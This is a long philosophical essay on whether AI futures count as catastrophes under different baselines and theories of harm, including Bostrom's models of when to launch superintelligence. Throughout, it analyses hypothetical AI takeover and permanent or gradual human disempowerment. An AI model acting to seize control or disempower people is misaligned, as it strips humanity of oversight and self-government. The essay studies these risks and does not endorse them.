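# Which baseline defines an AI catastrophe? Stagnation, the status quo and the best achievable future, judged by theories of harm

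## Why does the verdict on an AI future depend on what it is compared with?

Writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) apply the word "catastrophe" to human extinction and also to futures in which people survive, and may even live well, but permanently lose something large. In this literature, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value, expected value or potential of humanity's future, depending on the definition. Loss is comparative, so every use of the word needs a baseline, the state of affairs against which an outcome is judged better, worse, harmful or catastrophic. Two people can agree on every fact about an AI future and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe, because they use different baselines.

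### The confined future

Suppose that AI systems far more capable than humans take permanent control of the world. People and their descendants live longer and richer lives than people do today. But the AI systems permanently hold 95% of reachable resources (the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilisation could ever get to) and make nothing of value with them. Call this the confined future. It is a case of permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future to AI systems for good.

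Some people expect something like the confined future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats good lives on a tiny share of resources as a likely result of the current course of AI development. (In the title, "baseline" means the default course of events, not a standard of comparison.) The essay argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no motive to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. If it cared about them even slightly, it could give them excellent lives with a tiny fraction of its matter and computing power. The argument depends on that slight care, which one commenter doubts, pointing out that billionaires do not give strangers even a few dollars. The essay puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion and forecasts that humanity will get a sliver of them. The confined future is larger than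 that, since five per cent would be some 200 million galaxies.

To compare futures, we can score extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 100. The best feasible future is the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, which *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research group Forethought, defines as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If we also assume that value is proportional to the resources used well, the confined future is worth 5, because humanity has 5% of the resources. Endless stagnation, in which nobody ever builds advanced AI and technology stays near today's level, gets a generous 0.1. Strict proportionality would put it much closer to zero, since the same essay suggests that a civilisation flourishing across a whole galaxy might be worth billions of times as much as one that never leaves the solar system.

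Forethought defines such numbers through gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. By the same rule, a guaranteed confined future is exactly as good as a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 95% chance of extinction. Guaranteed stagnation is as good as a 0.1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

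Many people would refuse bets like these. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) grants that common sense rejects a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction, however good the other possible outcome, when the alternative is a guaranteed world of a hundred billion free and happy people. Anyone who shares that intuition should doubt the proportionality assumption, and therefore the size of the gaps between the futures. The order of the futures is less open to doubt, because it depends only on the premise that more resources, used well, are better.

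The last ingredient is a set of odds for a world that goes ahead with AI, which is why stagnation has no row.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Confined future | 5 | 64% | 3.2 |
| A better future, still far from the best | 20 | 14% | 2.8 |
| Best feasible future | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| All outcomes | | 100% | 8.0 |

These values and probabilities are illustrative, but they are close to some people's guesses. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a reply that appears to come from the essay's author puts the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance that humanity wins a significant part of the cosmos at perhaps 2%. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses a chance of survival above 80% and a future that, given survival, is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. In the table, the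 chance of survival is 80%, and the average value given survival is 8 divided by 0.8, or 10.

### Four baselines, four verdicts

The status quo baseline is how things are now, before the event. Compared with this baseline, the confined future is a gain, because each person is better off than people are today. The loss of control might offset some of that gain, but *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) suggests that this loss is small, because the median person already has almost no power, does a job that somebody else would otherwise do, and has no control over the economy. This seems mostly right about individuals, but it leaves out what people can still do together, such as changing a government or abandoning a technology. In the confined future, they lose that ability too.

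The stagnation baseline is a world that never builds advanced AI and stays near today's level of technology until the last humans die. It differs from the status quo, which is the state of the world at one moment. The confined future is worth 50 times as much as stagnation (5 against 0.1). Someone who values human self-government for its own sake could still prefer stagnation, because the scale counts only how well resources are used and not who is in charge.

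The verdict turns negative against the expected-value baseline, which is the probability-weighted average value of the future before the event. That average is 8, so the confined future falls 37.5% short of it. This is slightly odd, because the confined future is by far the most likely outcome and no outcome in the table is worth 8. The verdict also depends on the odds. If a pessimist rules out the two better outcomes and gives their 16% to the confined future, the expected value drops to 4, and the same future is 25% better than expected. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether a definition should refer to lost expected value or to lost potential. The choice matters here because the confined future loses more than a third of the expected value but nearly all of the potential, if potential means the best that humanity could have reached.

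The remaining baseline is the best feasible future, compared with which the confined future is a 95% loss. Forethought counts it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, even if the AI conserves the human species as people have conserved giant pandas. Whether the confined future's value is "near zero" depends on the baseline, because a value of 5 looks close to zero beside 100 and enormous beside 0.1.

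### Three accounts of harm

Moral philosophers have their own dispute about comparisons, over when an event harms a person. Three accounts have received most of the attention.

On the temporal account, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they were before. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) gives the example of a brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points. She is still very intelligent, but she has lost some of her intelligence.

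On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* lists missing a flight as an ordinary harm, and missing a flight usually meets this condition. The traveller may be no worse off than she was an hour earlier, but she would have been better off on the plane.

On the non-comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be in a bad state, whatever the alternative. Unruh describes a patient born with a painful condition who has never been better off. The pain is bad in itself, so on this account whatever caused it harmed the patient.

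Most harms satisfy all three accounts. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, Bob is worse off than before, worse off than he would have been, and in pain. The accounts give different answers in less ordinary cases, such as a billionaire losing a thousand dollars. She is worse off on either comparison but is not in a bad state. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, thinks the loss harms her, though not severely; Seana Shiffrin, a leading defender of the non-comparative view, thinks it does not. Each account faces counterexamples that its critics regard as fatal, and none has won general acceptance.

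A person alive today who lives on into the confined future is better off than before, so on the temporal account nothing has harmed her. The same is true on the non-comparative account, unless living under permanent AI control is itself a bad state. On the counterfactual account, the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, which we have not yet specified.

### Accounts and baselines do not pair off

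The temporal account of harm comes with its own baseline, which is roughly the status quo for each person. The counterfactual account's baseline is much less clear. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, argues that a counterfactual is tractable only when it removes a particular event, and "what if there had been no AI?" does not yet specify one.

The phrase "what would have happened" can refer to different alternatives, depending on what we imagine removing. If we remove every AI project for good, the alternative is stagnation. If we remove only one company's decision to build, a rival would probably build a similar system, perhaps with the same result. If we remove only the haste, the alternative may be safer AI built later. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers this last alternative. Humanity could take its sliver within ten years, or it could pause and perhaps get far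 more by starting the intelligence explosion (the rapid self-improvement of AI) in a thousand years. In the example's numbers, the confined future is 4.9 better than stagnation and no different from a rival's confined future, but it is 15 worse than the future worth 20, if delay would have led there.

Northcott accepts the general consequence that one event can both harm and not harm the same person. In a case he adapts from the philosopher Fred Feldman, someone lives happily in country X but would have lived even more happily in country Y. Living in X harms them relative to living in Y, but not relative to living in some poorer place. On his view, there is no further fact about whether living in X harms them full stop, although the answer is objective once someone has fixed the contrast. Johansson and Risberg disagree. They hold that an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects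 their well-being, and they see it as an advantage of this account that harm does not vary with context. That dispute is about the word "harm". Even if they are right, a claim that one future is better or worse still requires a comparison with another future.

None of the three accounts of harm uses the best feasible future as its baseline. The temporal account compares a person's condition with their past condition, and the non-comparative account makes no comparison. The counterfactual account uses what would otherwise have happened, which is almost never a future at the 99.99th percentile. Northcott's contrasts could be extended to include the best feasible future, but he acknowledges that nearly everyone who has ever lived would then count as harmed relative to a world without ageing or disease. The expected-value baseline doesn't fit any of the accounts either, because an average over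 possible futures is not a condition that anyone was ever in or would have been in.

### Harm to someone and a bad outcome

Suppose the thousand-year pause would have led to a future worth 20. Nobody alive today would have seen that future without some way of surviving the wait, so building AI now has not made them worse off by the missing 15. The outcome is still 15 lower on the scale, but it is hard to identify anyone who suffers that loss.

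Whether an event harms someone is a different question from whether its outcome is bad. In Northcott's analysis, an event harms someone if it causes their well-being to be lower than in the relevant alternative, so harm requires a person who is harmed. Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's wording of the idea that it cannot: "what is bad must be bad for someone". This idea is the core of person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. On impersonal views, an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. The best-known impersonal theory is total utilitarianism, which adds up well-being regardless of whose it is.

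Parfit's depletion case is the usual argument for the impersonal side. A community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse. A choice this large also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in the depleted world would never have existed under conservation. Their lives are worth living, so the choice has made none of them worse off. Most people still judge that the community should have conserved its resources.

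The confined future partly resembles depletion, which leaves people living poorly in place of other people who would have lived well. But in the confined future nobody lives poorly, and what is missing is mostly additional people, who would have used the other 95% of reachable resources. Someone can condemn depletion and still agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people.

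Some of the missing value may still be a loss to particular people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a fixed share of resources also limits how far individuals can develop and, in the very long run, how long they can live. If safer AI built soon enough would have lifted those limits for people now alive, then on the counterfactual account those people are harmed, even if they live comfortably in the confined future. The rest of the 95% is a loss only on an impersonal view. By contrast, extinction caused by AI would kill everyone alive at the time, so we don't need a theory of population to identify whom it harms.

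## Is an AI future harmless if people end up better off than they are today?

The present is the easiest baseline to apply because we can observe it. The confined future is a gain by this measure, and also under the temporal account of harm, which compares people with how they were before. But philosophers have found serious problems with this account, and "before" is harder to define than it seems.

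### Harm as a loss

The temporal account has few defenders. Zhou defends it in *What it means to suffer harm* but calls it the "most unpopular" account. Judith Jarvis Thomson held a version in 1990 but had rejected it by 2011, as Rabenberg notes. Others keep only part of it. On Unruh's hybrid view, a person suffers harm if they are in a bad state or if their well-being is lower than it was. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that worsening over time is necessary for harm but not sufficient. The event must have caused some interest of the person to fall below its earlier level.

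*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a similar account, the causal account with a historical baseline, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. Replacing "leaves" with "causes" matters in a case that Unruh discusses, in which a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline. A crude temporal account implies that the doctor harmed her, because she is worse off after the drug than before it. The causal account implies that the doctor did not, because the disease caused her decline and the drug only slowed it.

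Both accounts fit the ordinary idea that harm is a loss. Suppose Batman intends to give Robin a set of golf clubs, but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had never tried the clubs, so on the counterfactual account he has been harmed. Most people would say he has only missed out on a present. Unruh, who borrows the case from the philosopher Duncan Purves, adds that people generally have a claim to compensation for losses but not for missed benefits. A comparison with the past is enough to distinguish the two, since Robin has as many clubs as he had yesterday and so has lost nothing.

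### A recovery that never comes

The same feature makes both accounts miss some harms. Suppose a fever lowers a patient's well-being from 80 to 40. She would be back at 80 tomorrow, but someone gives her a drug that keeps her at 40 for ten more days. The drug has not lowered her well-being, so it has not harmed her on either account, even though she would have been 40 points better off on each of those days without it. Rabenberg gives a milder example, in which someone prolongs a man's cold by a day by turning up the heating. Rabenberg thinks this is enough to refute the historical view.

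Unruh replies that the patient is already suffering harm, because she is worse off than before she fell ill, and that the drug makes this harm more severe by prolonging it. As a rough measure of severity, Unruh multiplies the well-being lost by how long the loss lasts. If the fever alone would have lasted five days, its severity would have been 200 (40 × 5). With the drug it is 600. This reply works only for people who were once better off, so it does not cover a child born with a painful condition whose cure someone blocks. For that case, Unruh can use the non-comparative half of the hybrid.

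Thomson suggested another defence, that the patient immediately loses her good chance of recovery. Rabenberg objects that preventing any benefit would then be a harm, which brings back the problem of Robin's golf clubs. He also points out that someone who is already as well off as possible has no chance of improving, so such a chance cannot be part of being well off. And people want good chances for what they may lead to, whereas the components of well-being are worth having for themselves.

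Perry tentatively offers a narrower argument, that a body has a natural tendency to heal and that blocking this tendency sets back an interest the patient already had. He admits that the argument is risky, since one could describe almost any missed improvement as a blocked potential.

Rabenberg's solution is to add a clause under which preventing a benefit harms people who stay badly off as a result, but not people who are already well off. If a pill would have turned a healthy man into a bodybuilder, stopping the pill from working does not harm his health. People in the confined future also live well and miss only a further improvement, so on Rabenberg's rule the missing 95% harms none of them. The rule would, however, count as harmed anyone whom the AI systems left sick with a disease that safer AI was about to cure.

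### A decline that speeds up

Now suppose a patient is already getting worse. Her well-being is 60, and an illness will lower it by 10 a year until it settles at 20. A poison takes her to 20 at once. If we compare only the start with the end, she loses 40 either way, and the poison seems to make no difference. Unruh's measure avoids this problem by adding up how far she is below her starting level each year. Over four years, the total is 100 without the poison (10, 20, 30 and 40) and 160 with it (40 each year). The poison is responsible for the difference of 60, but to calculate it we need to know how she would have fared without the poison, which is the counterfactual comparison that the temporal account was meant to replace.

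Perry can accept this. He allows that we may need counterfactuals to establish what caused what, or how much compensation someone should pay, but holds that the harmfulness of an event depends only on how people fare before and after it. This position is coherent, but it loses much of the baseline's appeal for judging AI, which was that we can observe the present and don't have to estimate how a civilisation would have fared without AI. If people were already losing control of their institutions before AI arrived, a comparison with today does not show how much of the later loss is due to AI.

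Death is also a problem for a strict before-and-after comparison, which implies that even extinction harms nobody, because the dead have no level of well-being that could be lower than before. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2024) suggests several replies. Death may strictly be a prevented benefit, which we call a harm because killing is so gravely wrong, or it may be a non-comparative harm. Or a person who is about to die may already be worse off, because her prospects are part of how well she is doing. This last reply is Thomson's idea again. If lost prospects count when AI kills people, it is hard to see why they should not count in the confined future, where AI permanently removes people's chance of something much better.

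### The level we have and the path we are on

"Status quo" can mean the level of well-being we have now or the path we are on. Suppose average well-being is 50 and rising by one point a year. If AI brings it to 60 and holds it there, after thirty years people are 10 points above today's level but 20 points below the 80 they would have reached on the earlier path.

Online arguments about AI risk often depend on whether the status quo includes humanity's future prospects. Some people say that most of us judge futures by comparing them with the present, and that it would be absurd to put the loss of galaxies that nobody owns or counts on in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. Others answer that the chance to reach those galaxies is part of the present. They argue that humanity is the only intelligent species we know of, that nothing has yet stopped it from spreading, and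 that this open future is the status quo until much more capable AI exists. A fair objection is that humanity might never have reached the galaxies, because another disaster could come first, debris in orbit could block the way into space, or people could decide that the journey costs too much.

The path reading can also undermine the case of the people who use it. If "the path we are on" means what will probably happen if nobody changes course, then the confined future, the most likely outcome in the example, is the status quo and involves no loss. It involves a loss only if the path means the average over all the outcomes, which is the expected-value baseline.

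Perry gives a better account of what people have now and could lose, because he includes their options. He discusses an example from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a kidnapper keeps a model away from the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before. Perry replies that the kidnapper took away her option of entering. In his view, that loss of autonomy is the harm, and the missing million is a consequence of it. He is less sure that the organisers would harm her by cancelling the pageant.

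Nobody alive today can settle a distant galaxy, so losing the galaxies is at best like the cancelled pageant. But people can already act together to change a government or abandon a technology, so losing that power to permanent AI control is more like the kidnapping.

Perry also denies that a person's interests add up to one overall level. On this view, a rescuer who has to break someone's arm to save her life still harms her, even if saving her justifies it. Zhou's account also covers harm in some respect, which a person can suffer while gaining overall. On both accounts, people who live on into the confined future have been harmed, even though they are healthier and richer than before. We can conclude that nothing has harmed them only if we measure their lives by a single total or think that control over one's future is worth nothing in itself.

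### A loss too slow to notice

Whether someone is better off than before depends on which earlier time we use for comparison. Unruh discusses the case of Cesar, whose well-being starts at 0, rises to 10 and then drops to 1. He ends up worse off than just before the drop but better off than at the start. Unruh suggests that the right comparison is usually with the time just before the drop. But if Cesar is deciding whether to take a pill that causes the temporary rise, he should compare the result with his condition before taking it.

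The just-before rule fails when change is slow. Suppose people face no competition for the reachable resources today, but lose 3% of their remaining share each year from now on. After a century they hold just under 5%, which is the confined future. Anyone who compares each year with the one before will never find a catastrophe, because people never lose more than 3% of their share in a year. Comparing with a fixed starting date reveals the loss, but somebody has to choose that date and defend it to people who have only known a smaller share.

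Some definitions of catastrophe have a similar gap. The philosopher Toby Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in sum. Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes him in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) and argues that this view overlooks one way AI could ruin humanity's future. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI suddenly destroys humanity or its potential, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms pile up until they cross a critical threshold.

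Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually wear down the systems that keep a society stable. The society becomes less resilient, and eventually these risks converge and set off an irreversible collapse. A year-by-year comparison would show the collapse, but would attribute it entirely to the final year and not to the earlier years that had made the society so fragile.

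*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that need not end in a collapse. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and governments rely on citizens for taxes, military service and voluntary compliance. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight lose out to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Laws could slow this down, but the companies that gain from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence them.

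Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. In the relative kind, people stay wealthy, perhaps through capital ownership or a universal basic income, while their influence over the economy shrinks. They call this "an enormous loss of human potential" even if quality of life never falls below its current level. This outcome is close to the confined future, but it arrives slowly. Income would be a poor warning sign. In their simplified model, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers who compared their pay with today's would think they were better off until late in the process.

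Jedlička doubts that people would give way with so little resistance. He argues that feedback in both scenarios only makes things worse, and that both largely leave out organised opposition, which could slow or reverse the process. This slightly overstates the problem with Kulveit and colleagues' account, which does ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure on one system weakens the defences in the others.

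But Jedlička is right that people respond to their interpretation of a change as well as to the change itself, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. The baseline that the public uses could therefore affect what happens. People who check only whether they are richer than last year would see no reason to resist relative disempowerment until they were no longer able to.

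### Is the preference for the present a bias?

In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check for status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, we ask them whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they need to explain why changing it in either direction would not be an improvement. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. A good explanation might be that change is disruptive or risky, or that evolution has already brought the quantity close to its best value. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. Someone who opposes any AI more capable than today's, and would also hate to lose today's, faces the same question. They can give a good answer by pointing to the risks of going further.

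The test has less force against someone who merely compares the confined future with the present. They need not think that today's level is best. They can agree that the best feasible future would be better and deny only that missing it is a catastrophe.

A different thought experiment challenges them more strongly. Suppose humanity already held all reachable resources and used them well, and AI systems then took 95%. Almost anyone would call that a catastrophe, although humanity would end up with the same 5% as in the confined future and only its starting point would be different.

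One reply is that starting points do matter, because people may reasonably give losses more weight than missed gains. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. That doesn't show that they should, but people do build plans around what they have, and Seana Shiffrin, the defender of the non-comparative account, accepts that a loss can matter morally when someone had expectations or a personal investment in the thing lost. This reason hardly applies to missing out on distant galaxies, since hardly anyone has invested in them. Perry doubts that harms take priority simply because they are harms. He thinks that certain evils, such as serious illness, take priority whether or not they came about through a loss.

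The reply is reasonable, but a modest extra weight on losses cannot fully explain why some people find extinction far worse than the confined future. If endless stagnation means keeping roughly what we have, then on the example's scale extinction would lose us 0.1, while the confined future falls 95 short of the best feasible one. Losses would have to count 950 times as much as missed gains for the two to be equally bad. People who find extinction far worse must also have another reason, such as doubting that value grows in proportion to resources, or thinking that galaxies nobody had are no loss to anyone. Extra weight on losses also makes the confined future look worse, not harmless, because people there have lost control they once had over their future.

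## Is a world without advanced AI the right comparison?

The counterfactual account of harm compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Unlike a comparison with the past, it can therefore separate what AI does to people from what was going to happen to them anyway. The alternative is rarely a world where nobody builds advanced AI, which is the stagnation baseline, though many people assume it is. People in that world would not be safe either.

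### The nearest world without the event

Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, state the account in terms of possible worlds, which philosophers use to analyse "would have" claims. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. An event harms a person if and only if their life goes worse in the actual world than in the nearest possible world without the event. The nearest world matches our history until shortly before the event and obeys the same laws of nature afterwards. The size of the harm is the person's total well-being in that world minus their total well-being in the actual world. If the result is negative, the event was a benefit.

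The account easily explains how death can harm someone. If a woman dies at 20 and would otherwise have lived another 60 good years, her death harms her by the value of those years. We are comparing her whole life with the longer one she would have had, so we don't have to say how well off she is once she is dead. Pitcovski and Peet criticize the account, but they think no existing rival can explain harms of this kind.

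This is one reason it is the most widely held account. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* gives another reason: a counterfactual comparison holds outside factors constant. Medical researchers do the same when they compare treated patients with untreated ones rather than with how the treated patients felt last month.

The account has well-known problems too. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) replies to five of them. Critics say the account can't explain how we could harm someone while benefiting them, finds many harms where there is only one, and blurs the line between harming people and failing to benefit them. It also has trouble with people who would not otherwise have existed, and with harms that a second cause would have brought about anyway. Klocksiem argues in part that these comparisons depend on context, as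 "would have" claims usually do.

### Many worlds without AI

The alternative to a launch depends on what we imagine removing, and the smallest change leaves us far from stagnation. If a company launches a superintelligent system on a Monday, the nearest world without that launch may be one in which the system launches on Tuesday because a server needed repairs. To reach a world that never builds advanced AI, we have to add something that permanently stops everyone from building it. The obvious candidates are a collapse of civilisation and a permanent global ban, and either would change much more than AI.

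*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways even a pause could go wrong. Enforcing it might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, and a treaty could drive it into secret programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. Some of these dangers are speculative, but they show that an enforced ban would change the world in other ways besides removing AI.

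We could instead compare a launch with the launch of a safer system. A natural standard for "safer" is what the developer would have done if it had met its moral obligations. Immerman discusses and rejects a similar account of harm. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler has done what a parent should, but has still harmed the dog. A developer could likewise take every precaution it owed anyone and still harm people. Comparison with a safer launch measures only the harm due to carelessness, which is part of the harm a launch might do.

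Immerman's own proposal is to compare an act with the agent doing nothing to the person affected. The usual account compares it with what would have happened otherwise, which can be different. Suppose a girl hits her brother on the shoulder. If she hadn't, she would have pulled his hair, but if she had left him alone, she would have annoyed somebody else. The usual account compares the blow with the hair-pulling, while Immerman compares it with her leaving him alone. The difference matters when a company launches a dangerous system but would otherwise have launched an equally dangerous one. On the usual account, the launch makes nobody worse off, whereas Immerman compares it with the company launching nothing.

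That still doesn't make stagnation the baseline. Immerman holds everything outside the agent's conduct constant, including what competitors do, and the agent does nothing only for as long as the original act would have taken. This would produce stagnation only if the agent consisted of everyone who could ever build AI and did nothing forever, and such a group is hard to see as a single agent. The stagnation baseline is therefore a poor guide to what any particular developer has done to people, and makes more sense for judging the whole enterprise of building advanced AI.

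### What chance does to the comparison

Even when we know which event to remove, there may be no fact about what would have followed. In an example from Pitcovski and Peet, Ruth is driving towards a junction, where she plans to toss a coin to decide which way to turn. She will very likely find treasure if she turns right, and very likely be kidnapped and enslaved by a gang if she turns left. She dies suddenly before reaching the junction. The worlds in which the coin lands heads are as close to the actual world as those in which it lands tails, so if the rest of her life would have been worth either 5 or −5, her death is anything from a harm of 5 to a benefit of 5.

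Pitcovski and Peet can accept that verdict about Ruth. They worry that the problem spreads to almost every event if physics is chancy, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply. In most of the nearest worlds in which the woman who dies at 20 lives on instead, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 or 6. In a tiny share of them, a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in agony, and the rest of her life is worth −10. All these worlds share our history up to her death and have our laws of nature, so they are equally near. Her death is then anything from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10, and the account doesn't imply that dying young was bad for her.

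The obvious repair, ignoring the freak worlds, has odd results when the actual world is itself a freak. Suppose a man's life is heading for a total of −100 when a process begins that would raise it to 150. An event halts the process but makes possible an extraordinary stroke of luck, and he ends up at 200. The event has benefited him by 50. Had it not occurred, its absence would have benefited him by 250, because the event would normally have left him at −100. So its absence would have been the greater benefit, even though he is better off with the event.

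A history without AI would contain junctions like Ruth's even without quantum physics. A world that gave up AI might enjoy a century of peace, or suffer an engineered pandemic in its tenth year. The practical response is to average over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. With a fair coin this puts Ruth's death at 0, which matches neither of the lives she might have had, but we can estimate an average. Averaging also changes the question from whether AI has harmed people to whether it improves their prospects.

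### The cost of going without

Bostrom estimates these averages for people alive today. He denies that a world without superintelligence is a risk-free baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day and he expects the dangers from other new technologies to grow. He rejects some critics' comparison of AI development to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is not already dying. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

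Immerman would say that a company that simply doesn't build AI fails to help the people who then die of old age, but doesn't harm them. It is less clear whether a ban would harm them. Pitcovski and Peet describe someone who plans to surprise a friend with a concert ticket. If he keeps it, the friend has only missed out on a present, like Robin with the golf clubs, but a thief who steals the ticket during the night does harm the friend. A government that stopped a company on the verge of curing ageing would be rather like the thief, but much less so if the cure were only a distant possibility.

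Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

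Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

The threshold depends mostly on how much people gain if AI succeeds. If success adds only 20 years, giving people 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. The threshold is higher if success also improves the quality of those years, as the figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show.

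| Years left after success | Quality of life compared with today | Highest risk at which launching is a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Same | 97.1% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 | Same | 33.3% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 66.7% |
| 60 | Ten times as good | 93.3% |

The running example has a 20% risk of extinction, which is below every threshold in the table. If all survivors get 1,400 years, life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,120. If they get 60 years, it rises to 48. The model counts only the length and quality of people's lives, so by its measure the confined future is a complete success if the medicine is good enough, even though AI systems hold 95% of reachable resources.

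A launch can also raise life expectancy and still harm people. If it does kill everyone, each victim loses 40 years on average compared with stagnation, however good the odds were beforehand.

### How long to wait

Never launching and launching today are not the only options. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait, at the price of ordinary deaths in the meantime. People die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining years are

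E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point, the expected years gained from a little more safety research equal the years lost to ordinary deaths.

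For example, if the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 18.6%. Starting from 20%, this takes about eight months. In this model, repeating the calculation each year doesn't postpone the launch forever, as some readers worried it would, because the risk at which to launch stays the same while the actual risk keeps falling.

Here are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

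| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is fast, the job is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. (The paper also gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year. This looks like a slip, since its own formula gives about 31.)

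The delays are a poor guide to how dangerous the launch would still be. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 69%. Someone who faces an initial risk of 80% would therefore wait 14 years and then accept a 69% chance that everyone dies.

People who care less about the distant future should accept less risk. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which he calls medium. It shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18. If waiting brings no extra safety, the highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%, instead of 97%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises to 72%.

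Bostrom then accounts for the possibility that people value extra years less once they have many. Few of us, for example, would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying at once. This caution lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years, assuming discounting, doubled quality of life and an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

Bostrom's more elaborate models also have separate phases for the time before anyone can build superintelligence and the time after. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In most of his scenarios, it is therefore best to pause for months or a few years at that stage, and in some it is best to get there sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on developers stopping once they have the system,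 when the pressure to deploy it may be greatest.

### Who counts, and who decides

The models count only people alive today, so they would show no loss if everyone became infertile but lived happily to a great age. Most people would consider that end of humanity a catastrophe. Critics add that if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way and accepted a 97% risk of extinction for a small chance of very long lives, we would almost certainly not be here.

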